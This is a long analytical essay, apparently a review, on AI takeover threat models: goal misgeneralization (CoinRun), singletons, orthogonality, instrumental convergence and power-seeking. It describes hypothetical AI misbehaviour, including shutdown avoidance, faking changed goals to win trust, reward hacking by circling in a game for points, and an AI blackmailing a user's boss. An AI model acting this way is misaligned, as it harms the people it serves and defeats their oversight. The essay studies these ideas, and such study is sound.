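In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that developers cannot choose what an AI wants, because training is based only on how the AI behaves. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change to each of a model's parameters would affect its score, then adjusts all the parameters to improve that score. This strengthens any internal process that produces high-scoring behaviour, including processes nobody intended.

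*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the book's website, explains this with squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter and wanted descendants could work out that it should store nuts, but that would take a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winter long before they could have had one. Natural selection gave them an urge to hoard instead. It likewise gave people's ancestors a liking for sweetness, which led them to nourishing food, but people can now make sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories. Natural selection also favoured sex because it led to children, but people now use contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one once they had the technology to make Oreos.

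The book applies this to an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to delight its users and keep them paying. Mink develops preferences that delighted users satisfy moderately well, as berries moderately satisfy a taste for sugar. A powerful Mink might find something it likes far better, such as conversations in gibberish. Training would not have removed that preference, because no user ever typed the gibberish that would have revealed it.

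*IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the book and its critics on the forum LessWrong, describes a real case from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to play the video game CoinRun, always putting the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training, so the AI could have learned either goal. Placing the coin at random during training helped the AI learn to go for it, but the researchers had to know which two goals the original training had failed to distinguish.

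The most important published reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* from the AI company Mechanize, challenges the comparison with evolution. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Evolution therefore has only coarse control over an animal's motives, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. On this view, contraception shows what happens when a designer can influence a mind only indirectly, and developers have much more direct control over the minds they train. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also replaces natural selection with a process in which someone chooses the results.

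Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes kindness less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, which left no room for a complete guide to lying. People's ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the simplest way for genes to achieve that was to make them good friends. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so a model can learn to talk like a friend without becoming one. They add that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

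This is a good answer to anyone who takes friendly conversation as proof of friendly motives. It also weakens their own analogy. If gradient descent differs from natural selection in the respect that made people kind, human behaviour is poor evidence of what gradient descent will produce, good or bad. *IABIED Book Review* defends part of the analogy by pointing to a common two-stage training method. Developers first train a reward model on human preferences and then train the chatbot to satisfy it, much as genes build a brain's reward system and the brain then learns from it. The resemblance holds for that method, though developers can replace a bad reward model in weeks.

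*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, another post on LessWrong, argues that the analogy with evolution hardly matters any more. It says researchers should study how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations rather than reason from evolved animals such as squirrels, just as they would estimate casualties in the war in Ukraine from reports of that war rather than from the average for all wars. This is right for today's models, but less helpful for a system powerful enough to overthrow its developers, because they cannot safely give it a real chance to do so and it might recognize a fake one.

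### From unknown values to a confident forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict", yet they are nearly certain that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a lottery. A player has no idea which number will win but can be very confident that hers won't. If only a tiny fraction of possible goals reflect human values, and training can't select goals precisely, then almost any goal it produces will omit concern for people.

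The comparison works only if training picks goals somewhat as a lottery picks numbers. Critics whom the review cites reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything. Take three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Every curve of the form

y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through all three, whatever the value of c. At x = 3 the curve gives y = 3 + 6c, which can be any number at all. A straight line is only one possibility among infinitely many, so a counting argument would say that a learner has almost no chance of finding it. In practice large networks often do find patterns that hold for new data, because their training favours some solutions over others.

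That defeats the bare counting argument, but it does not show that training favours good values. A preference for simple solutions helps only if the simple solution is the one the trainer intended. In CoinRun, running to the end of the level was a simple solution, but the trainers intended the agent to collect the coin.

The lottery is also a poor comparison because a language model learns from an enormous body of human writing, so its wants are hardly a random draw from all possible wants. Barnett and colleagues say that human drives better explain every example of supposedly alien behaviour in the book. They do not claim that human drives are safe, and one of their examples is Hitler's antisemitism. But a machine with human vices would be much easier to predict than one whose wants made no sense to people.

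Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases the premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the general claim that knowing how selection or training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. That claim would apply to people too. Our distant ancestors never lived in cities of ten million. It would have been easy to foresee that their descendants there would want food, company and the good opinion of their neighbours, but hard to foresee that they would like ice cream. An AI's values might likewise be foreseeable in outline but surprising in their details, and if the AI were very powerful, one of those details could lead it to do great harm.

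### Domination by a single system

A superintelligence might be alone because nobody could compete with it. It would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton. In his reply to Vinge, he suspected that there might not be several independent agents after the singularity. In the usual scenario, a fast intelligence explosion turns a small lead into an overwhelming one.

Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. If their systems' capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 19% more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every week, the leader's is about 8,000 times more capable. The leader could then act before its rival caught up, perhaps by taking over the rival's computers. The forecast of an isolated superintelligence therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the systems improve. Critics dispute whether an intelligence explosion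 will occur at all.

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives reasons to expect AI to surpass humans quickly. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. In about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training without any human games.

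Go is a favourable case, though, because a Go program needs only a board, which a computer can represent perfectly. A project to rule the world needs factories, electricity and some way to stop its rivals. Rivals can also catch up by copying the leader's methods. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method, and other groups soon used it to build strong Go programs. A singleton therefore requires a lead that grows quickly, that others cannot copy or steal, and that its owner can convert into physical power before anyone reacts.

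An AI would also need a reason to take control. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on AI and natural selection, observes that power-hungry aliens make sense in fiction because intelligent aliens would probably have evolved, and evolution can produce a desire to dominate. An AI might have no such desire. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction without assuming one, as a side effect of a machine using the world's matter and energy for something else. Yampolskiy, who proved that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's actions, still predicts that all superintelligences will have the same instrumental goals (things they want only as a means). If this thesis, called instrumental convergence, is true, an AI with harmless ultimate goals could still have a motive to remove its rivals.

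Having no rivals would not by itself make a singleton cruel. A world government would be a singleton, and so would the merged machine that Good hoped to put under the United Nations. But people would have no outside help if a singleton treated them badly.

### Withdrawal into inner space

Smart also expects advanced minds to leave human affairs behind, but by going inward. At a Royal Society conference on extraterrestrial life in 2010, he presented his transcension hypothesis, which holds that intelligence everywhere tends to move into ever smaller and denser domains as it grows more complex. It would spend less effort exploring space and more on simulation and inner experience. At the physical limit, it would inhabit something like a black hole. Smart cites speculation by a few astrophysicists that a civilisation there might connect "instantly" with all the others that had done the same.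 They would then compare what they had learned and perhaps make something more complex, possibly a new universe.

This isolation is unusual because the minds withdraw partly to meet their equals. Smart expects these advanced minds to cooperate with each other but be indifferent to the space outside. He also expects them to be more ethical and empathic than living things, and he thinks people will increasingly choose to merge with them. Alex, the commenter who debated him, doubted that people would merge with machines and expected robots to become the main travellers in space.

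Bostrom predicted almost the reverse of transcension in his reply to Vinge. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation, spreading in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The two predictions conflict, so at least one must be wrong, although both men thought they could foresee the broad course of events after the singularity.

Smart bases his case on the claim that complex networks have always moved towards greater density and miniaturisation, which he sums up as "our destiny is density". Components have indeed shrunk, as a comparison between a phone and a computer from 1960 shows. But smaller parts do not necessarily make the whole system smaller. As transistors shrank, companies made vastly more of them and filled larger and larger buildings with them. An AI that wanted more computing power would have reason both to make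 each chip denser and to collect more material for chips.

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, which fits the transcension hypothesis but fits equally well with intelligent life being very rare. Transcension would also have to be nearly universal to explain the lack of signs, because even if a thousand civilisations turned inward, one that expanded would still be visible from a great distance.

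A superintelligence that withdrew might still not leave people in peace, because dense computing needs matter and energy, and the nearest supply for a machine built on Earth is Earth itself. People who refused to merge would be safe if the minds that withdrew needed little, or if they were as empathic as Smart hopes, but withdrawing does not guarantee either condition.

### Whether a sealed-off mind could become superintelligent

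All these forecasts assume that a machine can become superintelligent without a society around it. The philosopher David Chalmers's article "The Singularity", which he describes as an attempt to make the argument for a rapid intelligence explosion rigorous (*papers on AI and computation*), drew 26 commentaries. In one of them, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen (2012) rejected the idea that intelligence could arise in a closed system. He argued that intelligence depends on rich, constant interaction between senses, movement and the outside world, so superhuman intelligence could emerge only across a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain".

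Vinge feared that a confined superintelligence would talk its way out. If Heylighen is right, a confined machine would never have become superintelligent, and an AI that cut itself off would lose the source of its abilities. His argument implies that isolation is self-defeating, a stronger claim than that cooperation is beneficial.

Game-playing programs are evidence against the strict version. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself inside a computer, without human games or a human teacher. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, it could decisively beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after less than 24 hours of training. A closed system can therefore become superhuman at a task when the computer contains everything there is to know about that task. This is also true of much of mathematics, because a program can check a proof without information from the outside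 world.

Language models fit Heylighen's view better, though not perfectly. They have no bodies and learn mostly from text, which has far less bandwidth than sight and touch, so they are hard to reconcile with a requirement for high-bandwidth senses and movement. But the text records what billions of people saw, did and argued about, so the models draw on the kind of network he describes. This dependence may be temporary, because a trained model keeps what it knows when its owner copies it to a computer with no outside connection.

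Many models now also use tools to run programs and search the web, then read the results and try again. This gives them some of the interaction that a system limited to its training lacks. Simulation can supply more practice, but it is useful only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. An AI sealed inside a computer cannot work out whether an untested drug damages the liver if the answer depends on chemistry that nobody has measured. Heylighen is right that a mind needs contact with the world to gain that kind of knowledge.

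However, a machine that ran its own laboratories and robots could make all the observations it needed without people. Heylighen's argument is therefore good evidence against a superintelligence cut off from the world, but much weaker evidence against one that dominates or ignores people.

Heylighen and Bostrom also mean different things by superhuman intelligence. Bostrom's definition covers only single intellects, so Heylighen's global brain would not qualify if it were only a loose network. If it became connected closely enough to act as one intellect, it would qualify, but it would also have no outside rival, which would make it a singleton with people among its parts.

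## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

If nobody can check a superintelligence, people's safety depends on its goals. Some philosophers find this less worrying than it sounds because they expect that a mind that understands physics and economics far better than people do will also understand right and wrong better, and act accordingly. Their opponents think intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't improve them.

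### Shared means, different ends

People who doubt that greater intelligence brings better values usually start from the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as two axes along which agents "can freely vary", and claimed that nearly any level of intelligence could "in principle" be combined with nearly any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could devote that skill to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculating the digits of pi forever.

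Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis is only about what is possible, so engineers might still find it hard to give a superintelligence the goal they had chosen.

David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about morality and have no motivation to act on them. But Bostrom argued that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, yet a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent mind might never form them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and would choose agony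 on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, schedules his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because achieving them would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has more computers.

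The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. He called these aims "basic drives", which Bostrom quotes him as defining as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without feeling an urge to, because the consequences of not filing would interfere with other things they want.

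Bostrom added several qualifications. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. The need for intelligence can also shrink, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after fixing itself to a rock. An agent might change its final goals if, for example, others would make deals with it only once they could see that it valued keeping its word. Bostrom also conceded that nobody fully understood how the reasoning would change for an agent that might face rivals as powerful as itself. A modest goal, however, offers limited protection. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring equipment to check its count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it valued.

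Together, the theses predict that AIs with very different final goals would want many of the same means, but not that they would care about people or one another. A machine that wants digits of pi and one that wants to preserve coral reefs would both want electricity, and they might share a power station, trade for its output or fight over it. Bostrom accepted that people might arrange things so that the first machine could best get its digits by promoting human welfare. But it would stop behaving well as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

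### From knowing to wanting

One argument for a moral superintelligence would rule out such a machine altogether. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, credits it to the mathematician Olle Häggström. It can be set out in five steps:

1. There are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks (moral realism).
2. It is possible to know these truths (the denial of moral scepticism).
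3. A superintelligence would know them, because it would be better than people at finding out what can be known.
4. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (moral internalism).
5. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to do what is right.

Many philosophers accept at least some of this. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

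Immanuel Kant held that reason itself requires moral conduct. In his 2010 article on the singularity, Chalmers considered the possibility that if Kant was right, and if more intelligent minds are also more rational, an intelligence explosion could greatly improve morality. Chalmers left open whether Kant was right. Bostrom's treatment of Parfit suggests the reply that even if being fully rational includes being moral, a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational.

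Dung answers the five-step argument by asking what internalism means. Philosophers have long discussed the amoralist, who can write excellent ethics papers and give wise advice but feels no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. A strict internalist can agree that such people exist but deny that they are making genuine moral judgements, since by her definition genuine moral judgements motivate. Internalism therefore allows for a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine's declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

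The argument therefore uses "know" in two ways. If knowing moral truths means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence may well know them, but internalism doesn't guarantee that it will care about them. If knowing them means making moral judgments that move one to act, a superintelligence that knows them will care, but its intelligence doesn't guarantee that it knows them. A defender could define "superintelligence" to require the motivating kind of knowledge, but that definition would exclude machines that lack such knowledge and can still outwit people.

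The conclusion also has a weakness. Many internalists think that stronger motives can override a moral one, as when someone breaks a promise and feels bad about it. A superintelligence could therefore have some motivation to do right and still do wrong.

### Whether cleverer people are better people

Other critics rely less on definitions and more on how human minds work. Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI, the risk that it could end or permanently ruin human civilisation, uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that AI will surpass people refers to general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, while the premise that it could have any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals. People can also ask whether their goals are worth having. A machine with every human ability could do the same,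 and might decide that making paperclips does not justify destroying a planet.

Dung grants that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals but doubts it would have a motive to change them. In a shorter account of the paper, Dung gives the example of a football player who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so the change would be a mistake by the standard of his current goal. A machine that wants only paperclips would likewise see that learning to love people would lead to fewer paperclips.

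People do change their final goals, though. Bostrom mentions people who don't much like children but decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Dung replies that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Or people and machines may differ, because training fixes a machine's goals separately from its ability to reason.

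The first reply is weak, since people have starved themselves for a cause. The second may be right, depending on how developers train the machine. Dung's argument is strongest for an agent with a single final goal, because such an agent has no other standard by which to judge that goal. An agent with many vague, conflicting goals could use some of them to revise the others. If one was a mild wish to be fair, the agent might realise through better reasoning that its other plans were unfair, and it might then drop them. Whether advanced AI will have one clear goal or many vague, conflicting ones therefore matters more than whether Hume was right about beliefs.

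The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning develops together with other kinds of learning. According to Dung, Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that sensitivity to moral reasons and sensitivity to reasons in general may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton claims only that intelligence might normally bring moral abilities, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. His claim is consistent with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, and would be very good news if true. But the evidence comes from humans, whose brains evolved to handle both moral and other reasoning.

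Dung recounts historical evidence from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This is a poor test of whether intelligence improves values. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jews whom the regime had driven from their posts, so they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose it. Two German winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were committed Nazis. Even a strong correlation among humans might not hold for AI, because the humans in question had all been children, had mostly grown up in families and had needed other people's goodwill.

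### Understanding other minds

The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce thinks intelligence leads to kindness through empathy. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a passage from his essay "The Biointelligence Explosion", Pearce (2019) admits that the two seem unconnected at first, and that there is nothing obviously incoherent about a malevolent god. But what he calls a full-spectrum superintelligence would have a godlike ability to take the perspective of every other mind. On his view, indifference to suffering would be a kind of ignorance, because a being that fully understood someone's agony would know what it was like from the inside and could no more ignore it than ignore its own.

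Something a little like this occurs in mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which a person who sees someone else being touched feels the touch on her own body. She would probably not enjoy watching people get hurt. But understanding pain does not usually have this effect, and a skilled torturer uses that understanding to cause more pain. Pearce can reply that the torturer's understanding is incomplete. This may be true, but a machine would not need complete understanding to be dangerous. It could predict what people in pain will do without feeling pain, just as Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model can predict a drunk's words without drinking.

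Pearce's argument may therefore apply to one kind of superintelligence without showing that developers will build that kind. If they did, they might not like the result, because better values may not be the ones people would choose. Pearce says that such a mind would be no more distinctively friendly to humans than to Aryans, and he finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth. A being that felt the suffering of every farmed chicken might make drastic changes to human life.

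### Three routes to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways an AI might become kinder as it became more intelligent. It might treat people well because it benefited from doing so, acquire a lasting disposition to treat them well, or come to value their welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman concluded that each was either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepared for it.

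The first route depends on what people can do for the AI or to it. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) summarised a talk in which Fox attributed this kind of benevolence to others' ability to monitor, punish and reward. People may lack that ability when dealing with a superintelligence. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Benevolence* (JoshuaFox, 2012), Fox and other editors set a stricter condition, that benevolence towards people is useful to an AI only while people have roughly equal power. This is too strict because a strong party can gain by trading with a weak one, though it may gain more by taking what the weak one has.

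A lasting disposition to be kind would be safer, because it could survive after kindness stopped benefiting the AI. People often benefit from being honest by nature, since others can partly tell who is honest and prefer to deal with them. An AI might go further and make honesty one of its final goals, as Bostrom suggested, then let its partners inspect the result. If it did this while still weak, it would later have a reason to protect that goal from change, and its honesty might last after it became strong. But if inspection can't distinguish a real change of goals from a convincing performance, an AI can win people's trust with the performance alone and keep the goals it had.

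The third route resembles a moral shift that Fox and the other editors attribute to Kant, in which a person who has been kind for personal gain comes to value kindness itself. The wiki entry objects, as Dung later did, that an agent that replaces its goals becomes less likely to achieve its current ones, so a sufficiently powerful AI would avoid the shift. This objection assumes that the AI controls how its goals change. People seldom decide to become fond of a colleague, and a model doesn't choose how gradient descent changes its parameters. A developer can therefore produce a change that the model would have had no reason to make.

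All three routes begin with an AI that does not already care about people. If developers could make it care from the start, the same reason that keeps a selfish AI from becoming kind would help to preserve that concern. The argument against moral improvement therefore also supports getting an AI's goals right early.

### Possible minds and likely minds

In *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, which repeats both theses. Goertzel agreed that superintelligence was probably possible and that its path would be hard to predict. But he thought Bostrom gave too much weight to what is possible "in principle". Classical thermodynamics, he wrote, allows in principle that a person's head could rearrange itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries much about it. He wanted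 to know which goals very intelligent minds would be likely to have in the real world.

Goertzel's own answer was that people will build, teach and use AIs, which will then change through contact with people and the physical world. AIs will therefore not be random picks from the set of all possible minds, so it matters little that most such minds would be indifferent to humans. He thought the danger was real despite this upbringing, but saw no basis for calling disaster probable. He suggested experiments on less advanced AIs to find out when they turn against their makers.

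This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. It is less effective against Bostrom, who used the thesis to show that people cannot assume a superintelligence will be wise and kind. Goertzel's chicken is also a loaded comparison, because thermodynamics gives a reason to think the chicken extremely improbable, but nobody has an equally good theory of which goals training produces.

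Goertzel also objected to instrumental convergence. He asked whether a "wide range" of goals meant 90% of them or 0.01%, and said that nobody could give even a rough number. Survival and the pursuit of resources seemed to him like human concerns described in abstract terms. He compared the prediction to a dog predicting that all future superintelligent dogs would care mainly about sex, meat and running around in fields. He also argued that caring about survival could be a handicap, because an AI that can create any successor it likes has more freedom to design a winner than one that insists its successor must preserve its identity and goals.

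The comparison with the dog misses Bostrom's reasoning, which is that resources are useful for almost any project, whether or not an AI has a taste for them. The argument about successors is better, but it shows which AIs might win a competition, not what an AI would have reason to do. A machine that wants to compute digits of pi gains nothing from a brilliant successor with a different goal. If competition nevertheless favoured AIs that did not protect their goals, kind goals would be as likely to disappear as selfish ones, and good values would not last long.

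### Language models and the frame problem

Large language models, which did not exist when Goertzel wrote, give a much more definite picture of how an AI might take its values from people. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that these models absorb values along with knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He also claims that an AI devoted to a single goal could never become intelligent enough to be a threat.

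Heylighen begins with living things, which must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection has given them many internal guides to what helps and what harms them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. A language model has no such needs. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive to survive, dominate or compete. He thinks AI is more likely to flatter people than to fight them, because developers and customers select it for usefulness.

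This is a good reason not to expect an AI to want power for its own sake, but instrumental convergence does not require such a drive. An AI agent with a month-long task has a reason to keep running until the task is done, even if it is otherwise indifferent to its own existence.

Heylighen argues that models acquire values by learning to predict what people write. After "Killing innocent people is", for example, the word "evil" is much more probable than "OK". People mostly publish things that their readers will find acceptable, so a model that learns to continue their writing also learns to prefer acceptable answers. If someone asked it to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, it would suggest machinery and materials. Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

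The values in human writing are more varied than this suggests. The same training teaches a model how murderers talk in crime novels and how fraudsters write to widows, and a model given an opening in that style is likely to continue it. Heylighen accepts that criminals may misuse models and that developers need guardrails. He also imagines an AI that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss, which is a small example of a harmful instrumental goal. If common-sense values reliably ruled out such steps, the guardrails he recommends against blackmail would be unnecessary.

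His argument against the single-minded optimizer relies on the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. In a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the number of possible sequences is

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10,000^500 = 10^2000 forms. A mind that tried to evaluate every option would never act. Heylighen argues that intelligent beings escape because their values direct their attention to what matters before they start to calculate. Language models do the same with values learned from people. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no such filter. To remove every obstacle to its goal, it would have to consider termites, rust, tree roots, sunspots and nesting birds, then the ways in which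 its countermeasures might interfere with one another.

Heylighen is right that no mind can examine everything and that every intelligent system needs a filter. It does not follow that the filter must contain human values, or more than one final value. AlphaZero faced the explosion of possibilities he describes. Through self-play it learned which moves were worth examining and which positions were likely to win, and it ignored nearly everything else. Its thousands of learned preferences about where to look all served its only goal, which was to win.

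Acting in the world is much harder to learn than chess, because nobody can replay the world millions of times and see who won. An AI probably needs to learn what is relevant there from human records, as language models do. But it can use that knowledge without sharing the values behind it. A con artist, for example, has to be good at picking out exactly what his victim cares about. An AI pursuing power would face endless possible obstacles, from termites to sunspots, but so do factory owners. They still build factories by dealing with the likely problems and buying insurance. An AI could likewise do great harm even if it pursued power imperfectly.

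Dung's earlier paper raises a further difficulty for Heylighen. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to earn it very well, within limits such as not making the reward too rare. Some systems have learned to circle endlessly in a video game because doing so earned points. Language models go through reinforcement learning too, so rewards can reshape the values they absorbed from text. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of difficult real-world tasks from any reward. If it couldn't, intelligence and goals would be less independent in practice than they are in principle under the orthogonality thesis. Heylighen expects that a model pushed hard to maximise one measure would find loopholes in it, but would also become less creative and less intelligent.

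Heylighen shows that a system built on human writing starts very far from a random goal. But he also praises such systems for having many inconsistent values and expressing different ones in response to different prompts, which he says makes them adaptable. This flexibility is a problem if we want stable values, because a model that behaves well in one context may act on less attractive parts of human writing in another.

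### Whether AI agents would seek power

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence outright. Two philosophers have recently examined it more closely. They focus on power because money, information and survival all give an agent more of it. The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent scores each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome, weights the scores by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest total. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney treats them as random. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Under the simplest of his four definitions, an agent gains power if it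 can bring about everything it could before and something else.

Suppose one door leads to a choice of tea or coffee and another to a choice of tea, coffee or water, and the agent is equally likely to prefer each drink. With probability 1/3 it prefers water and takes the second door. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it tosses a coin. It therefore takes the second door with probability

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

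Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose greater power in this sense. If the extra power improves the agent's options in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as greater power too, because a surviving agent could get much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. Option A lets it rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers A, because A guarantees a good result and B gives only a 5/6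 chance of one. An agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Predicting which option most agents would choose therefore requires knowing something about their goals.

The ranking is clear only for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. It is at least as good as anything else for every agent of this kind, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an AI has a real chance of becoming a singleton, an agent that controls almost everything. It may predict little when an AI has many strong rivals, because trying to seize power is then risky and takes a lot of resources.

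An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings she asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

Tarsney accepts, with limits, that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He does not defend the orthogonality thesis or argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals. He also does not defend the claim that it is hard to align AI (to make its goals match what people intend), and says he is unsure whether it is.

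Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on what else the argument for catastrophe needs. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control of its future permanently and catastrophically.

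Thorstad largely accepts the first claim but denies that it establishes the others. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some power, but very few want to rule the world. Anyone arguing that AI would cause a catastrophe has to show that AIs would care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

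The example is persuasive about people, but having several goals does not always restrain an agent. Suppose an AI scores the loss of human control as minus 1,000 points and each laboratory it builds as plus one. It will leave people in charge unless it expects a takeover to bring more than 1,000 extra laboratories. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping". He agrees that it could lead to disaster but finds no good argument that developers will build such agents.

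Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, which showed that for most ways of assigning rewards to states of the world, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Being shut down leaves an agent in one state for ever, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world in the model, so by the same theorem most reward assignments would favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sensible agent would do.

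Thorstad's deeper objection is to the idea of "most" rewards. The theorem compares an agent's actual values with versions that assign the same numbers to different outcomes. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but nothing in his upbringing made that swap likely. An AI's training may likewise make some values far more probable than others. This states Goertzel's point more exactly, and it also limits what can be inferred from Tarsney's random agents.

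Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models make severe misalignment unlikely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to. But Dung's amoralist could have given the same reply, so it is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do if it had the laboratories and nobody could stop it.

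## What game theory says about when cooperation lasts

An AI that doesn't care about people might still treat them well if that serves its goals better than harming them. Game theorists study such cases by assigning a number to what each party gains from every combination of choices. The numbers are invented, but they make it easier to see which assumptions a forecast of peace or conflict depends on.

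### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

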